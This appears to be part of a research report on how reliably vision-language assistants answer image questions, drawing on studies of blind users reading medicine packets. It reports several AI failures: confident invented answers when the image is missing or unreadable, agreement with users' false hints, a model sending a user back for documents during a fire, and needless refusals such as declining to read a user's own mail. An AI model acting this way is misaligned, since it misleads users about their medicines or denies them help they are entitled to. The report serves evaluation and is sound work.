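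A check by the assistant itself is even less independent. Zhao and colleagues compared their method with Volcano, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer. On random POPE questions with false hints, Volcano raised InternVL-1.5's accuracy from 63.7% to 71.1% but lowered it for the other four models. LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 69.6%. The revisions may have repeated the user's suggestion because the question still contained it. A verifier for the packet should get the photograph and a neutral question, without the user's remark or the assistant's reasoning.

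A verifier requires an extra call and also rejects some correct answers. If errors are independent, the text-reading program in the example would disagree with a correct date on 4.5% of packets. An evaluator should count these rejections separately from the mistakes the program catches. She should compare the program with a second reading by the assistant at the same cost, and with a rule that needs no second system and uses the assistant's token probabilities to reject the same number of answers.

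## Can the assistant recognise when it should not answer?

Rejecting answers with low token probabilities leaves some requests unanswered but reduces mistakes on the rest. Using a separate detector or training the assistant to decline involves the same tradeoff. An assistant that refused every request would make no mistakes, so evaluating any of these methods requires at least two measures: the share of requests answered and the error rate among those answers.

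### Coverage, error and calibration

Coverage is the share of requests that the assistant answers. The error among answered requests is the share of those answers that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answers}}{\text{requests}}, \qquad \text{error among answered} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{answers}}$$

An assistant is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

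In a hypothetical set of 100 packets, a calibrated assistant is 95% confident about 60, 80% confident about 30 and 50% confident about 10. The expected numbers of wrong answers in these groups are 3, 6 and 5. The operator sets a confidence threshold and withholds every answer below it.

| Threshold | Coverage (%) | Error among answered (%) | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 14 | 0 |
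| 70% | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 60 | 5 | 29 |

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal. If a wrong answer does $C$ times as much harm as a refusal, and a right answer does none, the assistant should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds $1 - 1/C$. This threshold is 95% when $C = 20$ and 50% when $C = 2$.

This rule needs calibrated confidence, but an operator can also find a good threshold by trial without it. If the assistant overstated its confidence by the same amount on every answer, the doubtful answers would still have the lowest confidence. Calibration alone is not enough for a threshold to work. An assistant that gave each of 100 answers a confidence of 86% would be calibrated if 86 of them were right, but no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

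Even a useful ranking of requests may improve accuracy only modestly. Hong and Quan used the scores from their blank-image tests to decide which requests to decline. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.7 points when half of the requests were answered (50% coverage).

### Three reasons to decline

An assistant asked to read the expiry date on a medicine packet may be unable to answer for three reasons. First, the photograph may be missing, black or too blurred to read, in which case the assistant should ask for another. Second, a sharp photograph may not show the date, for instance because it shows the front of the packet and the date is on the back. The user then has to photograph something else. Third, the date may be visible, but the assistant may not know how to interpret it. A packet from Thailand might give the year as 2569, which is 2026 in the Buddhist calendar. If the assistant doesn't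 know this, it should refer the user to a pharmacist, because a new photograph won't help.

A safeguard against one of these problems can be useless against another. For example, a program that checks whether the picture fits the question would correctly accept the Thai packet, but the assistant could still get the year wrong.

### How often models decline unaided

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan et al., 2026) tested 28 models on 12,158 questions that can't be answered from the accompanying pictures. Some need outside context, such as whether locals or tourists mostly visit a shop. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion, or refer vaguely to "the thing". On average, the models declined to answer 21.3% of the time. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined most often (55.3%), and QVQ-72B-Preview, a model of similar size, declined least often (7.4%).

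These rates would be higher on a random set of unanswerable questions, because Zhu and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of five strong models had tried to answer it. The models are also old now, with o1 and GPT-4o among the strongest.

Refusing is also not always the best response. In a smaller experiment with five open models, the refusal rate was about 67% for false premises, 30% for missing context, 12% for vague questions and under 4% for questions of opinion. Few users would object if an assistant answered a question of opinion, such as whether a photograph of elephants evokes the interconnectedness of living beings. Guessing which "thing" the user means in a vague question is a more serious mistake, because the assistant could have asked.

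Zhu and colleagues then trained three small models to decline to answer. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate honest answers raised its refusal rate from 28.9% to 98.9%, but the average score for the quality of its reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Preference training raised the refusal rate to 83.0% and lowered the quality score only to 6.2. Because every question in the test is unanswerable, a model that refused everything would score 100%. Accuracy on MMMU, a general test with answerable questions, fell by about one point or less after either kind of training, so the model hadn't learned to refuse everything. However, MMMU doesn't measure how often the model would refuse an ordinary user's question about a good photograph.

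### Whether a model's confidence reveals a bad image

A model's own uncertainty seems the natural signal for when it should not answer. Miah and colleagues tested several measures of uncertainty in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions paired with either the right picture or an unsuitable one. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a random suitable pair above a random unsuitable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested some measures on different subsets, so small differences in score mean little.

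Asking the model directly whether the picture suited the question scored 0.82. Measuring how much the meaning varied across several sampled answers scored only 0.61, and checking whether the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded scored 0.55. A model may give the same made-up expiry date every time, so consistent answers are weak evidence that it read the date from the picture.

A classifier trained on the model's internal states did best, at 0.90. Hong and Quan also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of their nine models. These distinguished black pictures from real ones with at least 99% accuracy in every model, including the one that answered 99.4% of the time when given a black picture. So the models' internal states contained information that the picture was missing, but it often didn't affect what the models wrote.

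An assistant that says it is 90% sure of a date it has read on a packet might be right only 70% of the time. An evaluator can test this by having the assistant read dates from sharp and blurred photos of packets and give a confidence percentage with each one. The evaluator then groups the readings by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with the share of its readings that were correct.

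Assistants may not decline often enough when a picture is damaged. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise to their pictures, the five open models declined to answer 1 to 8 percentage points less often, whereas a well-calibrated model would have become more cautious. They suggest that the models could still recognise fragments and answered as if they had understood the whole picture.

### Scoring the match between question and picture

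An operator can also leave the decision to a program outside the assistant. Miah and colleagues published such a detector, called TC-LIA, in June 2026. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give a picture and a matching caption similar vectors, and it works without seeing the assistant's answer:

1. A pixel check rejects blank pictures and pure noise, using measures such as how much the brightness varies.
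2. CLIP's image encoder divides the picture into patches and processes them in layers. At each layer, the detector compares every patch with the question and averages the ten closest matches.
3. The detector averages these scores over the later half of the layers ("late"), subtracts the average for the earlier half ("gain"), and measures the trend across all layers ("slope").
4. It combines these numbers with the similarity between the question and the whole picture at the end ("final"):

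$$\text{score} = 0.50\,\text{final} + 0.25\,\text{late} + 0.15\,\text{gain} + 0.10\,\text{slope}$$

5. It passes the request to the assistant only if the score exceeds a threshold.

The idea is that if the user asks about a date and the picture shows one, the patches around it should match the question more and more closely in the deeper layers. If the picture shows a dog instead, the match scores should stay fairly flat.

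The researchers tested the detector on the same 19,004 samples on which 14 models had mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0%. The samples cover ten kinds of visual question, including questions about medical scans, documents and video. They were divided equally into four groups, in which the question came with the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of another kind, or a black picture. With the detector, the mirage rate was 7.5%.

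These rates are shares of all requests. A quarter of the requests had the right picture, so the highest possible rate is 75%. Of the requests with unsuitable pictures, the models answered 76% to 100%, and the detector let 10% through.

The published figures also imply that the detector refused at most 36% of valid requests. It correctly sorted 83.5% of the samples into suitable, unrelated and blank, and another 7.5% were unsuitable pictures that it accepted. The 36% limit assumes that the remaining 9.0% were all suitable pictures that it rejected. The true share is lower if it sometimes confused unrelated pictures with blank ones, which is harmless because it refuses both.

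The same calculation works for two other methods in the paper. In one, the assistant itself classifies the picture before answering. The other is an ensemble, a trained classifier that combines the assistant's classification with the detector's measurements.

| Model | Self-classification: unsuitable accepted (%) | Valid refused, at most (%) | Ensemble: unsuitable accepted (%) | Valid refused, at most (%) |
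|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 3 | 8 | 22 |
| Kimi-K3 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24 | 2 | 9 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10 | 31 | 8 | 27 |
| Gemma3-4B | 81 | 18 | 8 | 37 |

Asking the three strongest models here to classify pictures stopped most of their mistaken acceptances of unsuitable ones and led them to refuse few valid requests. The ensemble caught more unsuitable pictures but may have refused many more suitable ones. Gemma3-4B accepted most unsuitable pictures even when it had to classify them, so an operator with a small model has more reason to add a detector.

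The layer-by-layer tracking may also be unnecessary. After the same pixel check, the final similarity from SigLIP, a newer encoder of the same type, separated suitable from unsuitable requests slightly better than TC-LIA did (0.91 against 0.88). Either adds little running time, since the detector's measurements took about 0.17 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for the assistant.

### Comparing answers with and without the picture

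To test an answer with the counterfactual check, the software sends the question once with the photograph and once without it. If the answer hardly changes, the assistant may not have used the photograph, so the software withholds the answer or asks for another photograph. Asadi and colleagues recommend adding reworded questions to the comparison.

Asadi and colleagues cite a companion study, *MARCUS* (2026), which describes a system for heart diagnosis. The study's first author, Jack O'Sullivan, is also a lead author of the mirage paper. Three specialised models interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity), ultrasound and magnetic resonance scans. A coordinating program sends each question to the right model, runs the counterfactual check and combines the results. Asadi and colleagues report that the individual models produced mirages about as often as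 leading commercial models, while the complete system produced none.

This result is promising, but it comes from the system's own developers and needs independent replication. Zero mirages in 100 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The system's accuracy on its combined heart test was 70%, so it still had many other kinds of failure, although some of the other 30% could be refusals.

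The check has the same weakness as the labels in *Mirage Probes*. When an answer is predictable, a blind guess can match a correct reading, so a rule that blocks unchanged answers would withhold the correct reading. Asking for the printed date reduces this problem, because an invented month and year will rarely match the real ones. Software with access to token probabilities could also test whether they change when the wording stays the same.

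If an assistant's answer changes when the picture is removed, that doesn't prove it used the picture properly. *ECG Mirage* (2026) tested four open models on predicting intensive-care admission and clinical deterioration from patients' records, with the patient's own ECG, another patient's ECG or none. MedGemma did better with the patient's own ECG than with none, but no better than with another patient's. A test that only removes the picture would not detect this, so evaluators should also replace it with a different one.

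### Training a model to decline

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, from October 2026, traces mirages to two features of ordinary training. One is that ignoring the picture may cost the model very little. If $Q$ is the question, $V$ the picture and $A$ the answer, the best model that ignores the picture has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it by

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

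Here $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and the difference $I$ is the information the picture adds to the question. Suppose a model that reads packets perfectly has no uncertainty left. Ignoring the photograph then adds 0.69 to the loss if half of the packets are in date, 0.33 if 90% are, and 0.06 if 99% are.

Ordinary training data also pair every question with the right picture, so the loss doesn't determine what the model should do when the picture is black or unrelated.

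The method, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains only the projection between the vision encoder and the language model. For each question, it compares the right picture $v_0$ with four wrong ones and minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(q, v_0)/0.2}}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} e^{s(q, v_k)/0.2}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity between the model's representations of question and picture. The loss falls as the right picture stands out from the others. In the second stage, the model sees each of 3,000 questions four times, with the right picture, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind and a wrong one of another kind. It learns to answer in the first case and to decline in the other three.

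The researchers ran this recipe 15 times on ten base models. An AI judge, which read a description of each picture, found that the original models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of the unsuitable pictures. After training, the range was 2.9% to 18.1%. The true rates are probably lower both before and after training, because people in an audit agreed with only about 60% of the judge's mirage verdicts.

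Most of the improvement seems to come from the second stage. After the first stage alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate rose from 45.0% to 72.6%. The next table shows the results of training the same model on different examples from the second stage, using a smaller set of questions.

| Training examples | Mirages, all unsuitable pictures (%) | Mirages, wrong picture of same kind (%) | Valid requests refused (%) |
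|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7 | 37.2 | 1.6 |
| Right pictures only | 96.4 | 93.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and black pictures | 61.1 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| Right pictures, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3 | 72.0 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds of picture | 6.1 | 17.0 | 22.2 |

The second row should worry any company that adapts a model to its own product, because training on ordinary, correct examples removed nearly all of the model's existing tendency to decline. Wording can have a similar effect. Instructing the original model to answer directly raised its mirage rate to 89.9%. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about good pictures didn't help with bad pictures.

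The training also makes models refuse valid requests. Over four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point, the trained model refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of them. InternVL3-8B refused 6.2% in one run and 44.3% in the other. The second of these runs had the fewest mirages of all 15 runs, so a developer who measured only the mirage rate would have preferred it.

Lowering the score of the token that begins a refusal can adjust this balance afterwards. In one case, this cut refusals of valid requests from 29% to 10%, while mirages rose from 6% to 10%.

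Training also preserved more correct answers than a detector did. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model and a SigLIP detector each allowed mirages on 6.0% of unsuitable pictures. The trained model refused 29% of valid requests, and the detector refused 26%. The trained model answered 45.4% of all valid requests correctly, compared with 38.4% for the original model behind the detector and 55.2% for the original model alone. Dividing by coverage gives their accuracy on the requests they answered, which was about 64%, 52% and 56% respectively. The detector evidently discarded good answers about as readily as bad ones, which makes sense because it does not assess how hard a question is.

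The improvement carried over to question types left out of the training and to MMStar, a separate test, where mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy stayed about the same. But all these tests used the same types of unsuitable picture as the training. The training brought no measurable gain on HallusionBench, where the picture is the right one but easy to misread.

### A genuine photograph of the wrong thing

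Every method worked least well on wrong pictures of the same kind as the right one. Averaged over the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B runs, training cut mirages from 73.9% to 0.4% for black pictures and from 23.7% to 3.5% for wrong pictures of another kind, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong pictures of the same kind. TC-LIA had the same weakness. Its score for telling the right chest X-ray from another was 0.497, no better than chance.

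People find these cases difficult too. Two annotators judging responses for the training study disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong picture of the same kind, compared with 13 of 140 with a black picture.

Sometimes the wrong picture is attached, and nothing in the picture or the question shows it. A user might ask "Has this expired?" and attach last year's photograph of a different packet, or a hospital's software might attach another patient's X-ray to the question "Is there a fracture?" In both cases the question fits the picture, so neither the assistant nor a separate detector can catch the mistake from the picture and question alone, however well trained they are.

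The surrounding product often has information the assistant lacks. Hospital software can compare the patient number on the scan with the one on the request. A medicine app can display the name of the medicine it read, so the user notices if the photograph shows the wrong packet. It can also ask for a new photograph instead of letting the user choose an old one from the phone.

### What needless refusals cost

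A hypothetical medicine app receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them without a usable image. The assistant answers 60% of those 50 anyway, giving 30 unsupported answers. The operator adds a detector that catches 90% of those unsupported answers but also wrongly stops 8% of the 950 valid requests. The detector therefore prevents 27 unsupported answers and misses 3, but causes 76 needless refusals, nearly three for each unsupported answer it prevents.

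Suppose the assistant also misreads 4% of the valid photographs, and that the detector blocks correct and incorrect readings at the same rate. The detector reduces misreadings from 38 to 35 and unsupported answers from 30 to 3. Coverage falls from 98.0% to 87.7%, and the error rate among answered requests falls from 6.9% to 4.3%. Almost all the remaining mistakes are misreadings, so a stricter detector would add refusals but do little to improve accuracy.

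The result depends heavily on how many requests lack a usable image. If only 5 of the 1,000 requests did, the same detector would prevent about 3 unsupported answers and cause 80 needless refusals. In Miah and colleagues' test, three-quarters of the images were unsuitable, so a strict detector looks much better there than it would in most products.

The invented 8% is also optimistic. In the training study, a SigLIP detector set to keep mirages between about 6% and 8% refused 25% to 35% of valid requests, which would mean about 240 to 330 needless refusals in the app. At Claude Opus 4.8's rates from the earlier table, self-classification would accept about 8 unsuitable pictures and refuse at most 27 valid requests out of the same 1,000. The ensemble would accept about 4 and refuse at most 213. It could therefore add around 50 needless refusals for each additional unsuitable picture it stops,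 unless the operator resets its threshold for a setting where most pictures are suitable.

An app can catch some bad images before running any model. Ordinary software can determine with certainty whether a file arrived, and a pixel check finds nearly every black picture. The app can then use the detector only for pictures that might be wrong.

The harm from a needless refusal depends on what the app does next. If it asks for another photograph and that one works, the user loses a few seconds. But if the detector rejected the first photograph because the packet is unusual, it will probably reject the second too, and a user who has already taken two good pictures may give up and guess. After one failed retry, the app should show the user the enlarged label or refer her to a pharmacist instead of asking for a third photograph.

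## Do test results hold when people use the assistant?

An evaluator usually works with clear photographs and knows the right answers. A person at home may hold a packet at an angle, cover half the date with her thumb, and need the assistant because she can't read the print herself. Blind and low-vision people use assistants this way every day, and researchers have followed some of them doing so.

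### Photographs taken without seeing the result

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of the products when the photograph had no quality problem. Its accuracy fell to 75% when the photograph was blurred, badly framed, rotated or otherwise faulty, and to 69% when it had several faults. A test on clean photographs alone would have suggested an error rate of 2%, when the rate on faulty photographs was 25%. Rounded cans and nutrition facts panels also made errors more likely.

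Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of 265 photographs that blind people took of medicine packages. Only 46% were legible. A better model can't do much with the other 54%, because those users need to take another photograph.

This laboratory test used real photographs, but each model got only one per question and could not ask for another. *Say It My Way* (2026) followed 11 blind people through 363 everyday interactions with Be My AI, a commercial image-description app. When the information was missing from a photograph or unreadable, sending more photographs solved the problem 66% of the time. A test with one photograph per question therefore overstates how often people fail in the end. Still, one participant photographed a bottle from many angles and distances, asked the app for advice, and never got a clear picture.

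### Two weeks of everyday questions

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people were given VisionPal, an app running on GPT-4o, for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence, and users could then ask questions about the photograph. The researchers collected 551 diary entries and checked the app's output against the photographs.

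About 92% of the descriptions contained nothing false. The answers to questions were much worse, especially when the user wanted something read aloud. The table covers the 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph.

| Outcome | All questions (549) | Reading text or graphics (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, or incomplete but with nothing false | 63% | 41% |
| Contained false information | 22% | 35% |
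| Declined to answer | 11% | 18% |
| Ignored the question, or the app failed | 4% | 6% |

Excluding unanswered questions, 26% of answers contained something false, including 46% of answers about text. Many of these errors were small but serious, such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

The contrast with the descriptions arises partly because small print offers many more chances for error than a single sentence about the main things in a photograph. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and the researchers did not instruct it to express doubt, so a current app may do better.

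The figures are also favorable to the app because they exclude 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photographs. The researchers noticed that the app gave confident-sounding answers when text was unreadable, instead of declining. When it did decline to read something, it was mostly because it had classified the content as sensitive. It refused to read the details on one participant's mail but transcribed another's letter about his salary in full.

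Failed connections accounted for 18 of the unanswered questions, about 3%, and users could at least see these failures. VisionPal resent the photograph with every message, so the study doesn't show how often an ordinary app sends a question without its photograph.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues connect their results to research that found models become less reliable as conversations grow longer. Their own data can't confirm this, since conversations averaged fewer than two questions. In *Say It My Way*, 24 conversations lasted 8 to 21 turns, with mixed outcomes, but people keep talking when a task is difficult, so the length may be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. A cleaner test would be to ask the same question about the same photograph at the beginning of some conversations and at the end of others.

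### Access without having to ask someone

These error rates should be compared with what users would otherwise have had. In an earlier diary study by the same group, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of 316 descriptions matched what a person would have said. The participants and scoring differed, so 32% and 92% aren't directly comparable, but satisfaction also rose from 2.8 to 4.1 out of 5.

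VisionPal's users found uses that benchmarks would be unlikely to suggest. A Paralympic athlete checked on her guide dog while she ran on a treadmill. A man moving house used it to find a particular box and to see whether someone had collected the furniture he'd left outside. Eight people photographed their computer screens when their screen readers failed. One passenger got an inaccurate description of the buttons above his plane seat but still called this kind of access potentially "life-changing".

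Privacy is another benefit. More than half of the 86 blind and low-vision people whom Garg and colleagues surveyed emphasised using only AI when privacy matters most, and about two-thirds would most often use AI to identify toiletries and other personal products. Half of them still used remote human helpers for products at least once a week, so AI supplements human help more than it replaces it. If the assistant refuses to read a private letter, the user may lose that privacy by having to show the letter to a neighbour.

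### Errors that the user has no way to notice

VisionPal's users rated its trustworthiness at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings to only 6% of entries. Those low ratings usually followed an error that the user noticed straight away. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese. The app said there wasn't, but a friend standing nearby could see it. Ratings like these reflect only the errors people notice, so they can miss a misread dose or street number.

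Users' reports of success can also overstate an assistant's accuracy. In *Say It My Way*, users judged 83% of their ordinary-length conversations successful, while the researchers who checked VisionPal's answers found 57% fully correct. The apps and questions differed, so unnoticed errors may not explain the whole gap. But the participants did accept some wrong readings, typically of complicated layouts such as microwave panels and washing-machine knobs.

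One user asked the app for the expiry date on a bag of salad and got "February 2024", which the user rejected because the salad "couldn't be that old". If the app had invented a date three days ahead, the user would have had no reason to doubt it. Users therefore catch absurd errors and miss plausible ones, which is the opposite of what an operator would want.

People trust the assistant less when a mistake would matter more. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), an interview study, one participant would double-check a medicine but didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi. Others blamed themselves for poor answers ("garbage in, garbage out"), though according to the study, blind users often can't tell a bad photograph from a bad prediction. Garg and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which blind and low-vision people caught only half of an older recogniser's errors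 on common foods, even when they could try again.

Users' own experience can also mislead them. One VisionPal user gradually stopped cross-checking after a run of accurate answers. But an assistant that is wrong one time in 20 still has a 36% chance of getting 20 answers in a row right, so two weeks of accurate answers are little evidence that it is safe to rely on for medicines.

### Explanations make people decide, not decide well

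An app could explain its answers so that users know which ones to believe. He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believing without Seeing*. People recruited online saw a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but not the picture, and judged whether the answer was right. The participants didn't know that half of the answers were wrong.

In one version of the experiment, people judged each answer before and after reading the explanation. Averaged over seven groups who answered everyday visual questions, the share of "unsure" responses fell from 71% to 24% once the explanation appeared. Among those who decided, accuracy rose from 59% to 60%. So the explanation made people more confident about deciding, but not noticeably more accurate. Their bonus didn't depend on these early judgements, which may have encouraged some guessing.

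He and colleagues then added a score to the explanation. To compute it, GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the picture and answers them, which gives a visual fidelity score:

$$S_{\text{VF}} = \frac{\text{claims confirmed in the picture}}{\text{claims checked}}$$

A second score, contrastiveness, measures how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer compared with the alternatives. An assistant might say a medicine is in date because "the box is clean and the print is sharp". If both claims are true, fidelity would be high, but contrastiveness would be low because they fit an expired medicine just as well. The researchers multiplied the two scores and showed users the result as a percentage.

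The table shows the share of right and wrong answers that people accepted. The figures for right answers were calculated from the published rates. VizWiz contains questions and photographs from blind people, and A-OKVQA contains everyday photographs with multiple-choice questions.

| Questions | Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Difference (points) |
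|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Explanation only | 79 | 61 | 18 |
| | Explanation and a random score | 69 | 51 | 19 |
| | Explanation and the combined score | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| VizWiz | Explanation only | 75 | 55 | 20 |
| | Explanation and a list of confirmed and unconfirmed claims | 79 | 42 | 37 |

The random score cut people's acceptance of both wrong and right answers by 10 points, so it made them more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. Measuring only the wrong answers would have made it look like a successful safeguard. The combined score and the list of claims did help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

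When He and colleagues showed the same confidence scores under different names, including "AI confidence", people behaved almost identically. They responded to the size of the number, so a score that doesn't track accuracy will mislead them whatever the app calls it.

All of these results come from a laboratory. The participants weren't recruited for being blind, and they could neither touch the object nor take another picture. The answers they were given came from LLaVA-1.5, an old model, and contained far more errors than a good app's would. The scores also require a second model that interprets images more reliably than the first. On GPT-4o's answers to the VizWiz questions, the scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, although He and colleagues attribute much of this to an answer key that counted valid answers as wrong.

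### Patients, clinicians and journalists

People already ask general image apps medical questions. One participant in *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (2025) asked how much Tylenol to take. Several Be My AI users also wanted advice on medicines, and the app appropriately referred them to a professional. An assistant has to distinguish requests to read a packet from requests for advice on dosage. Refusing to read the tablet strength printed on the packet leaves a blind patient worse off, but how many tablets that patient should take depends on information that isn't in a photo of the packet.

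Unlike these users, a clinician with an X-ray can look at the picture herself, so the useful comparison is between her readings with and without the assistant. Suppose she misreads 10 scans in 100 on her own. If the assistant leads her to correct six of those mistakes but also to change four correct readings to wrong ones, she misreads eight. Neither effect can be worked out from the assistant's accuracy on a medical benchmark, even if the benchmark can't be solved without its images. A trial would have to record her first reading, show her the assistant's answer, and record what she changed. It should also include false answers, given how readily medical models themselves accept false statements.

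A journalist can't tell where a photograph came from just by looking at it. A genuine picture of a flooded street may be three years old, and an assistant can describe the water, cars and shopfronts correctly but name the wrong city. Checking the description against the picture wouldn't catch this. A fair audit would use photographs of known origin, including recent ones that can't have been in the training data, and show each one to several assistants more than once. It would also count how often an assistant says that the picture doesn't contain enough information to answer. The reliance experiment suggests that a fluent account of architecture and road signs could persuade an editor who doesn't know the city.

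The diary studies and the reliance experiment didn't measure either of these jobs, so their error rates shouldn't be used to estimate errors in a hospital or a newsroom.

### Finding the way

*Before We Trust Them* (Han, Seo and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI symposium paper, reports laboratory tests of how well models navigate. On a map with unknown squares, GPT-5 found a valid route, or correctly concluded that there was none, in 93 of 100 attempts. But the map was made of typed symbols, so the model didn't have to interpret an image.

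Given five frames from a video of someone moving through a building or street, GPT-5 identified the direction of the turn 64% of the time. The other 11 models scored between 37% and 53%, about what a coin toss would achieve. At 64% accuracy per turn, an assistant would get five turns in a row right about 11% of the time, assuming its errors were independent.

The models answered "right" too often, whichever way the turn went. Han and colleagues suggest that this may be related to sycophancy, because "right" can also express agreement. No user had expressed an opinion, so a bias toward that word explains the result just as well. Mirroring the frames would be a good check, because a model that follows the movement should then switch its answer.

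Nobody in this experiment had to walk anywhere, but the limited field evidence points the same way. VisionPal's users asked 21 questions about where things were, and nearly a third of the answers contained errors. Be My AI's terms of service state that it isn't intended as a mobility aid, yet about a tenth of the interactions in *Say It My Way* involved locating objects or getting oriented. One VisionPal user tried the app on a pedestrian crossing light. A warning in the terms won't stop people from using these apps to get around, but an app that recognises such a question could at least tell them not to rely on the answer.

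### The model that was tested and the model that answers

Han and colleagues' results show how much an app's answers can change when a supplier updates the model behind it. In a text-only fire scenario, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit in all 100 attempts. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the exit in 67 and sent the user to an office to fetch thesis materials in 32.

Han and colleagues take this as a sign that newer models aren't always safer. That's fair, but the newer model also solved the hardest typed map 73% of the time, while the older one never did. On the easiest map, the success rate fell from 100% to 66%. A single average would have hidden both changes. All 100 attempts also used the same prompt, so a slightly different fire might have produced a different result. An operator can check for such changes by keeping a set of her own photographs and questions and rerunning them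 with each new version, as part of monitoring after release.

Phones and headsets introduce another difference, because the full model often doesn't fit in memory. Developers can use a much smaller model or quantise the full one, which means storing each weight less precisely. With four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs about 4.5 gigabytes of memory instead of about 16.

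Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared the four-bit Qwen model with SmolVLM2-500M, which has about a fifteenth as many parameters. Qwen scored 56% on 2,000 questions about photographs, and SmolVLM2 scored 48%. The models also made different kinds of errors. In captioning, SmolVLM2 missed the object altogether in 47% of its classified errors, compared with 17% for Qwen, which more often named the right object but described it wrongly. On the questions, 20% of Qwen's classified errors were plausible guesses based on what such scenes usually contain, compared with 4% of SmolVLM2's.

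For the medicine packet, this could mean that the small model misses the date while the larger model gives a wrong but believable date. A user is more likely to notice the missing date. The classification is rough, though, because GPT-4o sorted the errors from the text alone.

The largest difference came from questions such as "Is it true that a dog is NOT shown in this image?" when the image did show a dog. The small model wrongly agreed in 98 to 100% of cases. Erol suggests that it processes the question as if the "not" weren't there, but a model that agrees with everything would give the same answers. Asking about an absent dog would distinguish these explanations, since a model that overlooks the "not" would answer "no". The scoring may also overstate the larger model's accuracy, because it counts as correct any reply with the letters "no" near the beginning, including "Yes, it is not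 shown".

These results concern replacing a large model with a small one of a different design, and are much weaker evidence about compressing the same model. Erol chose 100 photographs that the four-bit version of the Qwen model got right. On blurred copies, the model scored 97% at both precisions. He counts this as a three-point loss for the four-bit version, but his selection guaranteed its 100% score on the clear originals.

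The four-bit model's confidence is a more practical worry. It averaged 99.9% on the 2,000 questions, and every answer fell in the highest confidence band, although only 56% were right. No threshold on these scores can pick out the doubtful answers, and an app that displayed them would encourage users to accept wrong ones. Erol didn't measure the full-precision model's confidence, so compression may not be the cause of the overconfidence. The operator of a headset app has to set and test the threshold on the version that runs on the headset.

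## How run-time measures fit into an assurance programme

The operator of an app that reads medicine packets may have a confidence threshold, a second text reader and a rule for requesting another photograph. To show that people can rely on the app, she also needs an argument that connects these safeguards to a particular use. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, an assurance case. The safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power are one kind.

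### What an assurance case consists of

Lee and colleagues divide a case into three parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the app reads printed expiry dates correctly". Evidence is a trustworthy result or record, such as a set of test scores. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

People often leave out the argument that links evidence to a claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published framework for AI systems in which a claim about cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. An operator would make the same mistake if she wrote, "The model read 98% of test packets correctly, so the app is fit for home use." She would still have to explain why the test photographs resemble the ones people take at home, and why 2% is an acceptable error rate.

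The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that the supplier hasn't changed the model since the test. A defeater is a fact that would undermine the argument even if all the evidence were genuine. If the test team took every photograph in good light, the 98% figure is correct but is weak evidence of how well the model works in a dim bathroom.

Because so much depends on conditions, Lee and colleagues recommend writing them into the claim. In what they call an envelope-constrained claim, developers claim safety only within the range of conditions they have validated. The system must also detect when it has left that range and then stop, do less or hand over to a person. For example, the packet app could decline to judge a blurred date and refer the user to a pharmacist. The detectors and thresholds that make an assistant decline are therefore part of the claim.

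### What a driving system's case offers

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a safety case for SimLingo, which drives from camera images and takes instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might give an unsafe instruction, such as telling it to reverse when somebody is standing behind the car.

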